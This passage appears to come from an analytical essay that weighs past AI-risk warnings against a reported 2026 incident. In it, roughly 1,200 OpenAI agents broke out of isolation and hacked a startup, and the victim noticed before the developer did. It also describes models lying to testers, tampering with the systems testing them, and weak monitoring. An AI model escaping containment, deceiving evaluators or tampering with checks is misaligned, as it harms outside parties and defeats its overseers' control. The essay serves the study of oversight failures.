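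The break-in surprised even well-informed people. One of the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a "major warning shot" and listed what had been unexpected about it. Before starting work, this investigator had imagined a few agents breaking out separately, but the investigation found about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another. *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) reported that OpenAI called the incident "unprecedented".

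All the ingredients of the break-in were on record by June. Models had lied to outsiders during tests, tampered with the systems testing them, and become expert hackers. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving at all the major AI companies. Defenders of the older warnings can fairly cite this record against anyone who says that nothing pointed to the break-in. But no document scored here combined the ingredients, which were scattered among hundreds of pages about other dangers and are much easier to pick out after the event.

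The feature everyone missed most completely is the last one, that the victim would notice before the developer did. The warning framework assumes that whoever runs an AI system will look for the signs. In RAND's scenario, the government under attack struggles to identify the attacker, but no AI company is searching for models it has lost. The two OpenAI employees who reportedly complained to executives about weak monitoring during tests came closest. They weren't writing a threat model, but acting on their warning would have addressed the reason OpenAI learned of the break-in so late.
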